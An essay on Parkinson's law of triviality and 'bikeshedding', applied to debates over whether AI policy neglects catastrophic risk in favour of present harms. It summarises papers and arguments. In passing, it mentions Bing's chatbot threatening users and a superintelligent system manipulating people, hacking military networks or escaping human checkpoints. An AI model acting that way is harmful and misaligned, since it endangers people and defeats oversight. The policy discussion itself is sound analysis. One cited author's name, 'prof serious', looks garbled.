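# The law of triviality and "bikeshedding" in debates about AI governance

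## Parkinson's committee and the origin of "bikeshedding"

The law of triviality is the claim that the time a committee spends on an agenda item is inversely proportional to the money involved. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed it in 1957 in a story about a finance committee that approves an atomic reactor in minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. Programmers later took the word "bikeshedding" from the story to describe long arguments over minor matters that everyone understands. In the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), some writers make a similar claim, that policymakers argue about small, familiar harms and leave possible catastrophes almost unexamined. Others reply that those harms are not small. Few people on either side mention Parkinson, but they are arguing about the pattern he described.

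### The committee and its three items

*Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1957) is satire. Parkinson was a professor of history at the University of Malaya, and in his preface he recommends that libraries class textbooks on public administration as fiction and shelve them between Rider Haggard and H. G. Wells. He asks the reader to imagine a vast research establishment behind his essays, and one of his formulas includes the blood pressure of a committee's three oldest members. *This is why work will always fill up your time* (World Economic Forum, 2015) traces the book's title law, that work expands to fill the time available for it, to a humorous 1955 essay in *The Economist*. One early reviewer thought that no department could run as Parkinson describes, but that every piece of lunacy in the book came from watching real events. That seems a fair way to read the third chapter, where the law of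 triviality appears.

The committee in that chapter has eleven members. Item nine on its agenda is a $10,000,000 contract for an atomic reactor. Four members, including the chairman, do not know what a reactor is, and three more do not know what it is for. Only two of the remaining four have any idea what one should cost. The first, Mr. Isaacson, says he would have preferred other contractors and consultants. The chairman answers that the committee has already spent very large sums on advice and would have to spend as much again to replace it, and Isaacson asks for his remark to go into the minutes. The second, Mr. Brickworth, has no comment. The other members murmur agreement, and the chairman moves on after two and a half minutes.

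Item ten is a bicycle shed for the clerical staff, at $2,350. One member finds an aluminum roof extravagant and proposes asbestos. Another wants galvanized iron and thinks the shed could cost $2,000 or less, and a third doubts that the staff should have a shed at all. They debate it for forty-five minutes and may save $300. Item eleven is coffee for the meetings of another committee, at $4.75 a month, or $57 a year. The members debate it for an hour and a quarter, then ask the secretary for more information and postpone the decision to the next meeting. In the British edition, Parkinson gives the prices in pounds (£10,000,000 for the reactor, £350 for the shed, £21 a year for the coffee), and the debates last the same number of minutes.

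### Why the committee behaves this way

Ignorance explains part of it. Most of the members do not understand the reactor, and none of them will admit it. Brickworth does understand it, and he has good questions. He distrusts such a round estimate, and he wonders why the builders need to demolish an old building to make a new approach and why the budget sets aside so much for "contingencies". He keeps quiet because his colleagues could not follow the blueprint. He would have to start by explaining what a reactor is to people who would each pretend to know already. So putting an expert on the committee does not solve the problem, at least while the expert has to do all the explaining.

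Members also talk about the shed out of unease. Once the reactor is approved, some wonder whether they have been pulling their weight, and they use the shed to show that they are awake before the meeting ends. This detail is easy to miss in retellings. The reactor debate is already over when the shed comes up, so the long shed debate does not crowd it out; if anything, the neglect of the reactor helps prolong the shed debate. A chairman who cut the shed debate to five minutes would end the meeting earlier, but the reactor would get no more scrutiny.

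Parkinson never says that the reactor was a bad purchase. Brickworth's questions may have had good answers, but Parkinson objects that nobody in the room found out.

### The point of vanishing interest

If smaller sums always got more time, a $10 item would keep the committee there all night. Parkinson sees the difficulty and supposes that below some sum the tendency reverses, because members decide that the matter is beneath their notice. He calls that sum the point of vanishing interest. His guess is that it equals what an individual member would be willing to lose on a bet or give to a charity, and he proposes to settle the matter by research at racecourses and in Methodist chapels. He also sees a use for it. If the point lies at $35, a treasurer with an item of $62.80 can split it into one of $30.00 and one of $32.80, and both will go through without discussion. (On the same assumption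 the coffee, at $4.75 a month, might have passed unnoticed if a member had not multiplied it by twelve.)

Discussion time therefore rises as the sum gets smaller, peaks around the level of everyday household spending, and then falls sharply. Parkinson remarks that $10,000,000 and $10 may well get the same two and a half minutes, because the first sum is too large to discuss and the second too small.

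Parkinson's figures don't fit a literal "inverse proportion" even above that point. Minutes multiplied by dollars would have to give the same number for every item. For the reactor the product is 2.5 × 10,000,000, or 25,000,000. To match it, the committee would have to discuss the shed for 25,000,000 ÷ 2,350 minutes, which is about 177 hours, and the coffee for about 7,300 hours, or ten months of continuous discussion. If the shed took forty-five minutes, the reactor should have taken about six tenths of a second. At the British prices the shed would need roughly 1,190 hours, since the reactor costs ten million in either currency while the shed drops from 2,350 to 350. The figures support only a ranking, in which the most expensive item gets the least time and the cheapest gets the most.

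### How programmers got the word

Parkinson's bike shed owes much of its later fame to a 1999 argument among the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system that volunteers develop together, largely by email. One developer proposed that the sleep command, which makes a program wait for a given number of seconds, should also accept fractions of a second. Two sister systems already allowed this, and the change would not break any existing program, but the objections and counter-proposals went on for days, perhaps weeks. On 2 October Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish FreeBSD developer, told his fellow developers in *A bike shed (any colour will do) on greener grass* (Kamp, 1999) that this was the most blatant "bike shed discussion" the project had ever had. The expression must already have been in use within the project, because Kamp wrote partly for people who had asked him what it meant. His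 email became the standard explanation, and Karl Fogel's handbook *Producing Open Source Software* reprints it in full.

Kamp retold Parkinson's story from memory (he dates the book to the early 1960s) and changed it. Parkinson's committee argues about roofing, which affects the price, and never mentions paint. Kamp introduces the colour in his subject line, and it is a purer example of triviality because nothing depends on it. He ends by wishing that people could build a bike shed now and then without his having to care what colour they paint it.

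Kamp is also blunter than Parkinson about motive. Anyone can build a bike shed over a weekend, he says, so however good a proposal is, somebody will seize the chance to show that he is paying attention. Danes call this "setting your fingerprint", which means being able to point to something and say that you did it. Parkinson's committee members, by contrast, want to quiet a bad conscience. Kamp was also puzzled that people who had spent years in the project without bothering to make this tiny improvement became so heated when a junior colleague did.

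Kamp also changes the reason the reactor is approved. In his version, people let it through because they assume somebody else has already checked all the details. He credits this explanation to Parkinson, but it does not appear in Parkinson's chapter. There, the committee members stay silent out of embarrassment, although the treasurer does mention that a professor has approved the design. Unlike staying silent out of embarrassment, trusting an earlier check is often sensible, since no board can redo its engineers' work. It goes wrong only when the check was poor or never took place.

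### Has anyone tested it?

People who run meetings say they recognise the pattern. Shayne Kavanagh and Maria Church, writing for ICMA, an association of local-government managers, describe a city council that had a long argument every year over a $10,000 contribution to a local charity, which was 0.004% of the city's $250 million operating budget. They add a motive that neither Parkinson nor Kamp mentions, which is that a small topic lets members put off a large one that is contentious or uncomfortable. They also concede that a small sum can matter to people for reasons other than its size. All this is experience and anecdote, however, and people are less likely to tell stories about councils that spend an evening on a sensible capital budget.

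Researchers have taken up other parts of Parkinson's book. *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), for example, uses data on modern cabinets and a model of how opinions form in groups to follow up his claim that a cabinet stops working once it has more than about twenty members. Direct tests of the law of triviality seem to be rare. In one, *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*, Jordan (1979) went through the minutes of a standing committee of a local authority in Rhodesia for the year from August 1977, which covered 22 meetings, 315 agenda items and just under 41 hours of talk. Contrary to Parkinson's law, he found no correlation between the triviality of an item and the time it took. Items of $3,000 (in the local currency) and $7.8 million each took about 25 minutes, while one of $93,000 took 2 minutes and one of $74,000 took 35.

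The length of the agenda did predict how long the committee spent on each item. At meetings with five items or fewer, it spent about 26 minutes on each; at the one meeting with more than thirty, it spent under 5. This fits Parkinson's other law, that work expands to fill the time available, much better than it fits the law of triviality. Jordan suspected that understanding matters more than money, and that members talk longest about what they understand best. If so, the first of Parkinson's mechanisms would hold, but the law itself would not. But Jordan did not measure how well members understood the items, so this remains a guess. His report also covers only one authority and gives the sums of money for only four items.

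Littlepage and Poole (1993), in *Time Allocation in Decision-Making Groups*, put 91 students into 24 small groups and gave each group four decisions, one for each combination of easy or difficult and important or trivial. The groups spent longer on the difficult decisions than on the easy ones, the reverse of what happens in Parkinson's reactor example, although the students could presumably still follow the difficult ones. They spent more time on important decisions in only one of the two kinds of task. They also spent more time on items early in the agenda than on later ones. This last result supports an idea that Parkinson had mocked in his chapter through an invented Dr. Guggenheim, who studies the order of the agenda and has to flee a conference in his underwear.

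The most careful experiment tested individuals rather than committees. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) studied how long people collect information before they decide. In the game, which their working paper (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) describes in detail, a computer randomly picks one of two urns and the player guesses which one it picked. One urn holds six white balls and four black, and the other holds four white and six black. A correct guess earns $20 (Australian) and a wrong one earns nothing. Before guessing, the player can pay to see balls drawn one at a time, with each ball put back before the next draw. Each of the 162 students played 80 rounds at a single price of 10 cents, 50 cents or $1 a ball.

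The students did not follow the game's best strategy, which is to keep buying balls as long as the expected benefit of more information exceeds its price. With no information, a guess is worth $10 on average. One ball raises the chance of being right from 50% to 60% and the value of the guess to $12, so the first ball is worth buying even at $1. A second ball is not worth buying at that price, because it either confirms the first or cancels it, and on average the guess is worth no more than before. When balls are cheap, the player should wait for a clear lead of one colour over the other. At 10 cents a ball, that normally means a lead of five, which makes the guess about 88% certain.

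| Price per ball | Lead at which to stop | Average balls under the best strategy | Average balls the students took |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| $0.50 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The students stopped too early when they should have collected a lot, and took too long when they should have decided almost at once. These mistakes cost them between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. With practice, the students who paid 50 cents or $1 gradually moved toward the best strategy, but those who paid 10 cents kept deciding too soon.

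This result partly resembles Parkinson's committee, since too much thought goes where little is needed and too little where much is needed. But the prize was $20 in every round and only the price of information changed, so the experiment never compared a small stake with a large one. The students also got the order right. They took more than twice as many balls in the condition that called for the most as in the one that called for the fewest, though the gap should have been wider. Parkinson makes the much stronger claim that committees reverse the order.

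In the working paper, Descamps and colleagues favoured confirmation bias: players gave too much weight to balls that agreed with what they already believed. In the published version, they explain the pattern by "Fechner" errors, which are random slips in judging which of two options is worth more. Someone who should wait a long time has many chances to stop early by mistake, while someone who should stop at once can only err by continuing. Neither explanation has much to do with pride or embarrassment. If the second is right, even a person deciding alone will think too long about some things and not long enough about others.

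### Terms for the AI debate

When people apply Parkinson's story to AI policy, the shed usually stands for present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination (a hiring program that marks down women's applications), deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), fraud and loss of privacy. The reactor stands for catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. People in the debate also ask how large a problem is and, separately, whether it is tractable, meaning that effort spent on it can be expected to reduce it. The bicycle shed is tractable, since forty-five minutes of argument may save $300, and the reactor might have been too, if Brickworth had asked his questions.

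## The charge that AI policy dwells on small problems

The triviality charge is the claim that AI policy dwells on minor, tractable harms and neglects major or catastrophic risks. In a crude form it says that discrimination and deepfakes do not matter, which none of the writers below maintains. The stronger form is about proportion, and goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI risks are far larger than others. A biased hiring program can cost thousands of people a job. Loss of control over a very capable system could cost billions of people their lives, with no chance to correct the mistake.
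2. Legislators and regulators have limited time, staff and public attention.
3. They spend most of it on harms that are familiar and easy to act on.
4. The largest risks are at least partly tractable, so scrutiny now could reduce them.
5. Those risks therefore go by with little scrutiny while companies build more capable systems, and this is a costly mistake.

Parkinson's story does not depend on time being limited, since the debate about the shed takes no time away from the reactor. Critics of AI policy can also leave out that assumption and claim only that policymakers avoid the subject of catastrophe for their own reasons. This claim is safer because it does not assume that an hour spent on deepfakes would otherwise have been spent on loss of control.

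### Two writers who use Parkinson's story

In *Our Collective Bike Shed Moment*, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas (2026) explicitly applies the law of triviality to AI. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are already better engineers than most people, and that sceptics keep moving the goalposts, objecting first that the models could not code and then that they made too many things up. He suspects that people would shrug in much the same way if aliens landed in Central Park. He considers learning to use the tools a sensible plan for an individual for the next couple of years, but doubts that it will be enough for the coming decades. His main complaint is that even the people who ought to be debating this, including economists, policymakers and military planners, do not go into it deeply enough.

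Demirbas misremembers Parkinson's scene. He gives the reactor ten minutes instead of two and a half, and his committee argues about the colour of the paint, a detail from Kamp's retelling. These errors don't weaken his argument, but he offers little evidence for it. He never says which AI debates he considers trivial, and he names no law, hearing or summit. The major issue he has in mind is the arrival of a new kind of intelligence in general, not catastrophic risk in particular.

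Seven years earlier, Juvonen (2019), in *Stop bikeshedding AI ethics*, had applied the word quite differently, to the puzzle of a self-driving car that must run over either a baby or an elderly person. He points out that driving schools never teach anyone how to make this choice, because learners have more important things to get right, and a self-driving car likewise needs to recognise objects before it needs a way to choose whom to hit. People discuss the puzzle because it is easy to have a view on, and they avoid the question of when a self-driving car is safe enough to sell. Another year of development would always make the car safer, so somebody eventually has to accept an expected number of deaths. The company that decides keeps most of the gains, while other people bear much of the harm.

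In Juvonen's use of the analogy, the reactor is a present harm, since he was writing about cars that had already killed people, and the bike shed is an exotic thought experiment. This nearly reverses the usual mapping, and a critic of talk about AI catastrophe could use it unchanged. Calling an issue a bike shed means that it is easy and unimportant, not that the important issue lies in the present or the future.

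### What regulation overlooks

Some writers make the charge more carefully, without citing Parkinson. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that lawmakers in Europe and the United States aim mainly at immediate harms and overlook large-scale ones. A "black swan", in the writer Nassim Taleb's sense, is an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt identifies three kinds of AI black swan that the rules miss.

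One kind of risk comes from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Other companies build products on these systems, so a single defect can spread to all of those products. Kolt compares this to a 2017 security breach in which one flaw in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million people. None of the major American proposals he examined mentioned general-purpose systems, and neither did the first draft of the EU's AI Act. A later draft did, but it let developers avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions.

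The rules also barely address misuse. Researchers used adapted drug-discovery models to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, yet Kolt counts only two mentions of malicious use in the draft Act's eighty-five operative provisions. The remaining kind of harm is slow damage to social and political institutions. Kolt points to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which words all five of its principles as protections for "you" and so has no obvious place for harms to society as a whole.

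Kolt attributes part of the problem to product safety law, which focuses on whether a product will hurt its user and was the model for the AI Act. He adds that people, including lawmakers, overlook rare and extreme events in many fields, and that standard risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. He wants regulators to give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis, and to try several unrelated kinds of regulation so that they do not all fail together.

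Some of Kolt's criticism is out of date. He was judging drafts of the EU's AI Act, and the version adopted in 2024 does put duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Some of the large problems he finds neglected are also present harms. His black swans include chemical weapons, but also recommendation systems that push people toward extreme political views, and he thinks these systems have been doing damage for years.

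### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

Kolt wants more weight on the worst outcomes, and the philosopher Huw Price (2023) offers a reason in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

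A short calculation, which Price does not write out, illustrates the rule. Suppose that a risk deserves attention whenever its probability multiplied by the loss exceeds some fixed threshold. A loss a thousand times larger then deserves attention at a thousandth of the probability. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches (its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100). Human extinction would kill some eight billion people, more than a billion times as many, so its probability would have to fall to about one in 114 trillion to keep the expected number of deaths at the level the managers aimed for.

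Nobody could show that any powerful technology is that safe, so applying the rule mechanically would forbid a great deal. Price instead takes commercial aviation as his benchmark, at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and offers that as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He mainly wants an uneven burden of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse, and criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. By the same logic, people who want to set catastrophic AI risk aside have far more to prove than people who want to look into it. Price thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to meet that standard.

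This is a good argument for looking at a risk, but the triviality charge needs more. A legislature cannot work out from a low bar how many hours to spend, or whether the hours would help. Price himself refuses to choose between present and later harms. He concedes that time and money are finite, but says that regulation has to deal with both kinds of harm and that decisions made now may limit people's later choices. He also notes that by autumn 2023 the question of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, which is already more scrutiny than the reactor got in Parkinson's example.

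At international summits, that attention did not last. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on catastrophic risks. By the Paris summit in 2025, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the organisers had moved the international scientific report on AI safety to a side event, and the summit's chief had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". That looks more like Parkinson's meeting, except that his committee is too embarrassed to discuss the reactor, while the summit's chief seems to have thought existential risks a silly subject.

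### Waiting for proof

Demanding evidence can push large risks off the agenda even when nobody thinks them silly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians and researchers who want firm evidence of harm before governments commit themselves. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

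Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the harms. Researchers study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a chatbot not to insult a demographic group, for example, but subtler prejudice survives in the words and ideas that the model associates with different people, and is much harder to measure. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. And a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before its fatal tenth, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

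So a government that waits for proof will favour harms that somebody has already measured. This only partly supports the triviality charge, because a demand for proof can delay action on present harms such as subtle prejudice as well as on larger risks. Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser who sees too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify action.

They propose starting with rules that produce information. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that ignorance may justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. In Parkinson's committee, such process rules would have required the builders to answer Brickworth's questions in writing. The fifteen process measures they list include registration of advanced models,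 reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. None of the fifteen depends on a view about which AI risk is largest. As of February 2025, they credited the EU with nine in full and five in part, and the United States with one in full.

The evidence-first view still has defenders. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the chartered engineer prof serious (2026) warns that rules based on speculative harms can protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would show where the risks are. On this view, governments should instead build the technical capacity to watch closely and step in fast. Casper and colleagues also want governments to see more. The two positions differ on harms that might happen only once, because a fast reaction helps only if people are still able to react after the first accident.

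### Do Parkinson's mechanisms fit?

Of Parkinson's mechanisms, the one with the most support in the AI debate is that most of the committee do not understand the reactor. Demirbas and Juvonen both rely on it, and Kolt suggests that the complexity of large-scale AI risks may explain their neglect. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, makes a related point by comparing AI with climate change. Scientists can measure the climate with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and over forty years governments have built a scientific panel, a treaty and disclosure rules around it. For loss of control over AI, Chatonsky (who invests in AI companies) finds only a few underfunded institutes and some voluntary commitments. He calls the difference "the path of least resistance". Climate change is not a trivial problem, though, so if he is right, people neglect AI catastrophe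 because it is hard to measure, and they will deal with a very large problem when they can see it clearly.

A bike shed is easy to picture, and the public also seems to respond more to AI harms that are closer to everyday life. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various AI harms after reading about them. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. However, the trial did not test how policymakers spend their time, and people may understand extinction well but still not see what they could do about it.

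People who worry about AI catastrophe may also favor easy problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) claims that most AI safety researchers work on these instead of problems that could decide whether humanity survives. It calls the habit "streetlighting", after the person who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. The essay mostly assumes this claim without arguing for it, and it covers research rather than policy.

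Kamp's explanation is that everyone assumes somebody else has checked the reactor. Demirbas comes close to this when he borrows a joke from the novelist Douglas Adams, in which people fail to notice a spaceship because they have all decided that it is somebody else's problem. The joke differs slightly from Kamp's explanation, because people can leave a job to others without believing that it has been done. A legislator who assumes that AI companies know how to control what they build would be a closer parallel. None of these writers draws it, though Chatonsky does say that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a highly capable system shares human intentions.

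The members of Parkinson's committee talk about the shed partly to prove that they are awake. A legislator might back a bill on deepfakes for the same reason, to have something to show voters, but this is a guess, not a claim from any source. When prof serious complains of a "performance of concern" about AI, the targets are people who want to regulate speculative harms, so a wish to look busy could just as well produce too much talk of catastrophe.

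Another unattributed parallel comes from Parkinson's treasurer, who splits a bill in two so that each half falls below the point of vanishing interest. AI companies release their systems in steps, and each step may look too small to deserve a debate, even if all of them together would deserve a long one. This can happen without the companies intending it.

Brickworth understood the reactor but stayed silent, and this part of the story fits AI worst, because AI experts have been outspoken. Chatonsky cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. He also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed a statement that called reducing this risk a global priority. *Challenger*, as Price tells the story, is a better comparison. Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber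 seals argued for hours against a launch in freezing weather. Their managers heard the explanation but, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. If AI policy is like that, explaining the technology better to policymakers will not be enough.

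## Replies: the harms are not trivial and the comparison fails

In Parkinson's story, the bicycle shed is clearly the small item on the agenda. People in AI policy disagree about which issues are small, and critics of the triviality charge think that anyone who compares an issue to the bicycle shed has already assumed it is trivial.

### Present harms are not small

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the statement, signed by Sam Altman and others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected some of the angry responses in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The legal scholar Ryan Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, the unreliability of information and the exploitation of natural resources. He wanted people to concentrate on problems such as bias and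 loss of privacy, which "are actually happening". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that a focus on extinction implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make the same complaint in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, writing that misinformation and invasions of privacy appear "trifling" next to annihilation, although they are "hardly inconsequential".

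If these critics are right, the bicycle shed begs the question. Parkinson could treat the shed as trivial because its roof seemed to matter to nobody, whereas someone who loses a job to a biased program has lost a great deal. (One member's cheaper roof was asbestos, which many countries have since banned because its fibres cause cancer. Even Parkinson's trivial question looks less trivial now.)

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also object to the arithmetic. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, so the result exceeds any harm to people alive now. Loi and colleagues answer that dignity is not a quantity to be added up in this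 way. On the rights-based view they prefer, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They take long-term risks seriously but deny that those risks cancel present duties.

The careful form of the triviality charge survives most of this, because it concerns proportion and does not depend on claims about the far future. A catastrophe that killed the eight billion people alive today would violate their rights too. A legislature that accepts all of the AlgorithmWatch paper still has to decide how much time to give each problem. Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing a grid from corporate risk management that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is almost certain and has a lower impact. They compare governments to a chemical company that faces spills now and may later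 have to abandon its whole carbon-intensive business. A competent board would plan for both. Sætra and Danaher doubt that the grid will persuade everybody, since critics such as the linguist Emily Bender regard talk of extinction as a political tactic rather than an estimate they could correct.

The reply does damage the analogy, though. If discrimination and fraud are grave harms, AI policy looks more like a meeting with two reactors on the agenda than one with a reactor and a bike shed. It is then unsurprising that the committee spends a long time on one reactor, and the only fair complaint is that it neglects the other.

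### The distraction charge

Some critics go further and turn the accusation round with the distraction charge, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms already happening. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base this charge on the limits of attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023). Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Making extinction a global priority therefore leaves less time for surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. They point out that an asteroid could certainly kill everyone, yet societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because other problems are more pressing. They object only to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not to research on it.

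They also claim that putting extinction first may hamper work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not hamper work on extinction. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise that attention is scarce, because time spent on deepfakes is then time not spent on loss of control. Their better argument is that extinction sounds so terrible that it can distort funding and regulation in a way that a dull privacy bill cannot.

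They argue, in part, that extinction through AI is very unlikely. They compare the argument for giving it priority with Pascal's wager, in which a person should believe in God, however improbable he is, because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the size of the probability stops mattering. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that his own argument works even if the loss is finite.

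Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. They argue that a superintelligent system, meaning one better than people at almost any mental task, would still depend on people for electricity and chips. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and people could intervene at each step toward such an economy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that these later checkpoints might fail, because such a system, once built, could make money on financial markets, manipulate people or hack into military networks. Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build it at all. But people would have to recognise that they had reached that point and then agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI labs in 2023 to pause for six months,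 no lab did. Somebody also has to watch for the checkpoints, which is a reason to keep at least some officials working on the subject.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a milder version of the charge. It argues that policymakers will have to face existential risk eventually, but should devote most of their limited resources to more urgent harms. This argument relied on there being "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That premise no longer holds, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading labs. Present harms may still be more urgent, but nobody can now defend that ranking by saying that AI systems are far from being able to do AI research.

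Swoboda and colleagues also examine the distraction charge itself, which they reconstruct from articles and interviews as an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while they lobby to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public debate toward the future.
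- Politicians write laws for future systems.

According to the second premise, these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed others on deepfakes.

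They grant part of the charge. Lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, and so could companies that talked only about abstract future systems. Some work also involves a real trade-off, since cleaning biased material out of training data may do little about extinction. Overall, however, they judge the charge "largely unsupported". (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.)

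The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues is weak on the simplest version of the distraction argument, which it barely addresses. The argument made by Richards and colleagues does not depend on hype or lobbying, only on limited attention. Swoboda and colleagues reply briefly that attention is not always zero-sum. This is an empirical question, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no consistent distraction in the survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

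### What an hour of attention is worth

Policymakers also have a legitimate reason to focus on present harms, because they can do something about them. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can already teach people to recognise manipulation by AI and pay for software that detects it. Guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people gives a regulator nothing definite to do. Researchers have a similar reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist.

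A simple formula captures the point:

value of an hour = stake × improvement per hour

The stake is what people stand to lose, and the improvement is the share of it that an hour's work can be expected to save. Parkinson's committee may save $300 on the shed in forty-five minutes, or $400 an hour. The $300 is about 13% of the shed's price. To save the same amount on the reactor in the same time, the members would need to cut its cost by 0.003%. Even if the percentage they could save on the reactor were 4,000 times smaller than on the shed, they would still save more money by discussing the reactor.

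Suppose Brickworth had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a 3% saving, perhaps in the budget for "contingencies". The saving would be $300,000, so his questions would be worth $300 on average, as much as the argument about the roof. If the chance were one in a hundred, they would be worth ten times as much.

But most of the members cannot read the reactor plans, so an hour of their discussion may do nothing to improve the $10,000,000 project. It may even make the project worse, if they cut the contingency money to look thrifty and the builders then run into trouble. A committee with these members might therefore be right to talk about the shed. This is the best argument for using tractability as a guide, and it applies to any legislature that would regulate advanced AI badly.

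The reply is that improvement per hour can change. An hour spent hearing Brickworth explain reactors, or choosing an independent engineer, saves no money itself but makes later hours more productive. The committee may also find the easiest savings in its first hour on a neglected subject, and little in its tenth hour on a familiar one. The relevant measure is the value of the next hour, which may differ a good deal from the average.

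The same calculation for AI relies heavily on guesswork. Suppose a legislative committee has 100 hours to spend either on errors by medical AI or on loss of control over advanced systems. All the figures below are invented. The expected deaths from loss of control are based on a one-in-a-thousand chance that eight billion people die.

| Use of the 100 hours | Expected deaths without action | Share the work prevents | Expected lives saved | Per hour |
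|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Loss of control, low tractability | 8,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8 | 0.08 |
| Loss of control, higher tractability | 8,000,000 | 0.001% | 80 | 0.8 |

Working on medical errors saves more lives if the committee can remove only a millionth of the larger risk, but far fewer if it can remove a hundred-thousandth, and nobody can measure which is right. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, even the last row would fall to 0.8 lives for the whole 100 hours. A government can reasonably decide that a large risk is intractable, but only after somebody has looked into it, which Parkinson's committee never did.

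### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms from AI can build up into an existential catastrophe. She calls this accumulative risk: disruptions weaken society over many years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She distinguishes it from decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples humanity.

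Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information start to riot, and governments too busy at home to cooperate drift into war. A stronger society might have recovered from the blackout in about a month.

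*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the idea of a slow catastrophe to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described in 2002 how evolutionary development might erode humanity's core values. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies Kasirzadeh's version to jobs, arguing that declining shared prosperity could polarise and destabilise societies. Loi and colleagues sketch a chain from human rights violations to weaker democracies, failures of cooperation, and finally an inability to deal with existential threats.

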